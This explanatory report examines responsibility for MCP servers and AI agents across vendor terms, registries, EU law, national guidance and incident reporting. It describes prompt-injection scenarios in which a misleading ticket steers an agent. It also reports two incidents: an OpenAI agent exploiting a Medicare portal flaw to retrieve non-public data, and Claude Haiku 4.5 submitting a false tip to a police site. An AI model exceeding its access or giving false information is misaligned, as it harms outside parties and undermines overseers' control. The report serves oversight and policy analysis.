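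Claude may run a tool without asking the user if the tool is labeled "read-only". False labels are harder to detect than missing ones, which an automatic scan can easily find. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require similar labels and state that these labels "do not grant permission" or replace a person's confirmation of irreversible actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict tools that transfer money. Anthropic keeps them out of its directory unless it has approved them in writing, but customers can still connect unlisted servers that it hasn't reviewed. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) also ban such tools in apps that customers add themselves. Stein found that servers with payment tools multiplied during 2025, so users probably reach many of them without going through either directory.

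OpenAI's announcement to developers says that apps must meet its "quality and safety standards" before it publishes them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that OpenAI has not verified third-party apps and that customers are "solely responsible" for the actions they take with those apps. The two statements are legally compatible, since OpenAI can review an app without promising anything about the result. But a customer who had read only the announcement might expect more protection than the terms offer.

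The same terms require customers who use OpenAI's agent features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. A customer who clicks through approval prompts without reading them is still responsible for the result. Anthropic's terms ask users to make sure they have the authority to give Claude access to another service, according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms. At the bookkeeping firm, a support employee may have a login for the code repository but not the authority to connect an agent to it.

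Under OpenAI's developer terms, a server vendor must cover third parties' claims that arise from its app, and OpenAI's total liability to that vendor is at most $100, as far as the law allows. This limit applies between OpenAI and the vendor, so it doesn't determine what a customer could recover from either.

The official registry's maintainers promise the least. In its terms for users, Model Context Protocol (2025) accepts no responsibility for any server and urges people to evaluate each one before using it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and says the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. They leave code scanning to others.

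The registry accepts a server name based on a web domain only with technical proof that the vendor controls the domain. Anthropic's directory doesn't require such proof, but it has an advantage when a vendor moves a listed server to a new address. Existing connections keep using the old address until the user removes the server and adds it again, so a change to the listing can't silently redirect them.

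A review also has to be good enough to catch a harmful server. OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 registries and marketplaces, and nine accepted it. OX's summary doesn't name them, so the result isn't evidence for or against any of the three directories discussed here.

### Who could most cheaply have prevented two earlier failures

One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm most easily. The answer is more informative than a list of everyone who might have helped prevent it, but it doesn't establish legal liability.

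Chainstack, as the operator, was responsible for its internal MCP server, which had administrator rights and no login. It could have corrected either setting with a small change to its own configuration, and no host vendor or maintainer knew that the server existed. The safer default that Padilla recommends might still have helped, since Chainstack's staff would have had to turn the login off deliberately.

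The maintainers of the official Python library were responsible for fixing the flaw that could send credentials to an attacker. They could repair the check in one place, whereas operators couldn't see the flaw and users saw a genuine sign-in page. Some developers still had work to do after upgrading, but without the repaired library each would have had to find the problem and write a fix independently.

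It isn't yet clear who was responsible for the Mittwald breach, because the company hasn't published the cause. If the cause was a flaw in Mittwald's own code, Mittwald was best placed to prevent it, but if the flaw was in an open-source library, the library's developers could have prevented it for everyone who used the library.

Responsibility for prompt injection is even harder to assign, because no party has a remedy that is both easy and complete. Suppose a customer's ticket misleads the bookkeeping firm's agent into changing the code that calculates invoices. The ticketing company delivered the ticket correctly, and the repository server made an edit that its token allowed. Some server vendors disclaim this kind of responsibility in advance. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys, and *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from the threats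 it covers.

The remaining parties could each reduce the risk, but their options have limits or drawbacks. The company that trains the model can make it more resistant, but hasn't made it immune. The host vendor can require approval for every edit, but this can wear out the user's attention. The firm can remove the agent's permission to edit, but the agent would then lose much of its value. If the firm used ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms would make the firm responsible for the edit, even though the firm can't fix the model that made the mistake.

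## What laws and official guidance ask of each party

Contract terms bind only the companies and customers that agree to them, but laws can impose duties that a contract can't remove. Ignoring official guidance usually carries no penalty, though a court may consult it when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

Four EU laws matter most to a company that sells, runs or uses an MCP server in the EU. Legislators adopted all four before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, so none was written with it in mind.

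| Law | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work | Oversight, logs and risk management for high-risk systems; lighter duties for others | Partly in force; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Reporting in force since 11 September 2026; product rules from December 2027 |
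| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it for them | Report breaches of personal data | In force since 2018 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of defective products, including software | Compensate individuals for certain kinds of harm | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

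### The AI Act after the July changes

Legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems a week before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. The summary lists no changes on agents or their protocols.

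The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections contain most of the duties that would help someone oversee an agent. Providers will have to build in logs and ways for a person to intervene. Deployers will have to assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A provider will also need a written agreement with any company whose tools or services it builds into a high-risk system, and that could well include a server vendor. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the rule would not cover many published servers.

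Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on what it can access. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to qualify even if it can only read files. The bookkeeping firm's agent probably doesn't qualify, although it can edit the code that calculates customers' invoices.

The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, as the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery points out. Since that date, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which would matter if the firm's agent began replying to customers. Providers and deployers have also had to support AI literacy among their staff since February 2025. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The July amendments expanded the office's enforcement role, according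 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

Companies used to report software flaws mostly by choice. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, explains that the Cyber Resilience Act makes this a legal duty. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability they know attackers are using, as well as severe incidents that affect their product's security. *Cyber Resilience Act* (itcko, 2026), an online guide, lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

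Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A firm that only uses a server doesn't have to report under this law. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states too broadly that "all entities" must now report.

It is less clear how the Act applies to MCP's maintainers. The foundation behind MCP's official libraries may well be an open-source software steward, the Act's term for an organisation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use. The Act's article on stewards doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards next to manufacturers as if both already had to report. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* fits the Act better, as it says that stewards will use the platform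 "once applicable".

### A breach of the ticket server

Suppose the bookkeeping firm, the ticketing company and their customers are all in the EU. At 9:00 on a Monday in December 2026, the ticketing company discovers that an attacker has used a flaw in its hosted server to read the firm's tickets, which include customers' names and addresses. It tells the firm at 9:00 on Tuesday.

| Law | Who has to act | Deadline | Main uncertainty |
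|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The ticketing company tells the firm | Without undue delay | Whether a day was too long |
| GDPR | The firm tells the data protection authority | Friday, 9:00 | Whether the breach is too minor to report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The ticketing company reports through ENISA's platform | Early warning by Tuesday, 9:00; notification by Thursday, 9:00 | Whether the hosted server belongs to a "product" |
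| AI Act | Probably nobody | None | Whether the agent will count as high-risk once those rules apply |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody has to report; individuals may claim compensation | None | Whether the server and the harm are covered |

Under the GDPR, the firm is normally the controller, because it decides why it collects tickets, and the ticketing company is its processor. The firm has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to report it to the regulator, and European regulators generally treat a controller as aware once its processor tells it. If the breach creates a high risk for the customers, the firm must also tell them. The maintainers of MCP would have no duty here even if the flaw were in their library, since they never handled the data.

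The Cyber Resilience Act is the hardest to apply. It covers a product's "remote data processing", according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*, a guide from the security company Bright Defense. The term means processing that the product needs in order to work and that its manufacturer designed or had someone design. If the ticketing company sells an installed application that relies on the hosted server, the server is probably covered. If customers reach the service only through a browser or an agent, it may be an ordinary online service outside this law. A commercial server that people download and run themselves is much more clearly covered.

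The Product Liability Directive would probably give nobody compensation for this breach. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not the disclosure of private information alone. It protects only individuals, so the firm couldn't claim for its own losses. It is also unclear when a hosted service that its vendor updates every week counts as a product newly put on the market. A customer could still seek compensation under the GDPR.

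The answers change if the server had no flaw and a stranger's ticket instead misled the agent into copying the same details into a public repository. The firm would still have a personal data breach to assess. The ticketing company, however, delivered the ticket correctly, and its software may have had no vulnerability to report. The host vendor might have one to report, if a model's tendency to follow injected instructions counts as a vulnerability in the host. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include this tendency. But every current host would then have a known vulnerability that its vendor can't fully repair.

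### The joint guidance of May 2026

The broadest official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. It is advisory and doesn't mention MCP, though the NSA's own guidance later that month does. Much of the joint advice still applies to MCP, including its warnings about malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, persuasive tool descriptions, and permission checks made only at start-up.

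They divide their advice by stage and name the main audience for each.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; include points where a person can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Limit agents to an approved list of tools and versions; log tool use in readable form |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Begin with little access; make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain |
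| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor continuously; require a person's approval for high-impact actions |

Vendors and operators share the last two stages, but the agencies don't say which of them should do what, so each could reasonably assume that the other is monitoring tool calls. The agencies recommend that organisations "clearly assign responsibility and accountability" for errors but leave the assignment to each organisation. They hardly address server vendors, and mostly treat a server as a third-party component that somebody else has to check.

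The official guidance is more definite about approvals. System designers or operators should decide when a person has to approve an action, and the agent should never make that decision. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code doesn't clearly fit this rule, because designers chose the arrangement but a model decides which calls go ahead.

The most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would stop the bookkeeping firm's agent from editing its product, and perhaps from reading tickets with personal details. Few companies that have already connected agents to customer records are likely to follow it. The agencies illustrate a configuration failure with an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, but they don't say that nobody should have deployed such an agent.

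In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated some of these points, including the advice to validate third-party tools and integrations before deployment.

### NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on voluntary technical standards. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. The paper invites comments on how an organisation should identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to a person. It lists MCP among the standards that a demonstration project might use, but assigns no duties to vendors or operators.

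Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is also voluntary and mentions both MCP and A2A. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

| Guidance | Vendor | Operator | Mentions MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Build and test safely; share deployment and monitoring | Share deployment and monitoring; assign responsibility | No |
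| NIST concept paper | No duties | No duties | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Accept duties by agreement with the operator | Remain accountable; settle duties with suppliers and train users | Yes |

Singapore's approach is the clearest about who is in charge, because the organisation that deploys the agent remains accountable even when it buys the parts. But a small operator may not be able to negotiate with its suppliers. The bookkeeping firm, for example, can't change OpenAI's terms, and it may have no contract with the author of a free server.

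### An agent in a Medicare portal

These laws and guidelines mostly concern a company's own customers, data and products. But in two incidents in 2026, an AI company's agent acted on a public website during internal work and affected outsiders with no relationship to the agent or its operator. No published account attributes either incident to MCP.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it used a flaw in a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, to retrieve both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

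| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

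OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

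Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The dates support him, since 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent any notice. But the first 54 of those days came before OpenAI had documented the incident, and only better monitoring of the agent could have shortened that period. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, to 15 August.

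The government took the remaining nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff didn't check until the next afternoon. The email reported a "security vulnerability", and the staff first tested whether the flaw was real, as they would for any such tip. Senior officials might have heard sooner if the email had opened by saying that OpenAI's agent had entered the portal in June.

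### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

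Oversight failed before the model submitted the form, because nothing made it stop or ask first. Anthropic has since changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. It notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. It also told the other government agencies involved in similar cases and briefed the White House.

The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. They had a record of it, but an ordinary web form doesn't show whether an agent filled it in. Services Australia could have found the flaw in its own system. The Philadelphia site, however, worked as designed, so the information needed to recognise the incident was in Anthropic's logs.

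### Who has to tell an outsider

None of the four EU laws would clearly have required either company to warn the owner of the affected website.

- Under the GDPR, the duty to report a breach belongs to the controller of the data. For a portal like Medicare's, that is the agency the agent broke into. OpenAI also found no access to personal information.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer reports flaws in its own product to the authorities and informs its own users. The Medicare flaw was in the agency's system.
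- Under the AI Act, a maker of a powerful model reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The definition centres on deaths, serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so a false tip marked as spam would hardly qualify.

The six agencies' joint guidance doesn't fill this gap. It recommends planning how to deal with a compromised agent and sharing threat information with trusted partners, but it doesn't advise notifying an outside party whose system an agent has interacted with. The bookkeeping firm could face the same question if its agent, while investigating a fault, sent hundreds of requests to a supplier's server or submitted a false report there.

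Australia has moved furthest towards a duty to report AI incidents. After the Medicare breach, the government commissioned a review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. The third asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents. The headline of a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), is firmer than the recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

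The Australian government has announced wider plans, including a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until then, no Australian law sets duties specifically for an AI company in OpenAI's position, though other laws may still apply.

The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws of this type make a company liable if it didn't take reasonable steps to stop someone from doing harm on its behalf. Such an offence could be useful for agents because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says the Medicare incident was unintentional. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australia's existing criminal and privacy laws may apply to such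 cases.

A reporting law would need a sensible threshold. Agents visit so many websites that agencies couldn't read all the notices if companies had to report every unwanted form submission. Services Australia took a day and a half to see one important email. But a law covering only serious harm would leave out the police tip and possibly the Medicare breach. The law could instead require notice whenever an agent gets past an access restriction or gives false information to a public authority, even if no harm follows.

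### Whether MCP needs rules of its own

People who favour rules for MCP itself can argue that the general laws specify little. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security without specifying whether a server needs a login, and authorization in MCP is optional. A specific rule could require a login for any remote server that handles private data, or require vendors to tell operators when a tool's description changes. A regulator could check compliance with such rules quickly, and a small operator would know what to demand from a vendor. The rules could also name the party responsible for each check, which the joint guidance doesn't do.

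General laws stay current longer than laws written for one protocol. MCP's maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, so a 2025 rule on protecting session numbers would already be out of date. The maintainers plan a new version every six months, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties will start three and a half years after its adoption. A law limited to MCP would also miss agents that use A2A, a company's private connection or an ordinary web browser. Nothing published suggests that such a law would have applied to the Medicare breach or the police tip.

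Security law can also address most of the failures at Chainstack, such as a default password and excessive permissions, without mentioning AI. A company that ignores a general duty to protect its systems may well ignore a more detailed one.

The stronger argument is for general duties supported by technical standards. The Cyber Resilience Act already allows this, because a product that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standards body could write one for servers that agents use, with precise rules on logins, logs and changes to tools, and revise it without amending the law. Such a standard would do little for outsiders, however. Whoever runs the agent has to be responsible for notifying them, whichever protocol the agent used.
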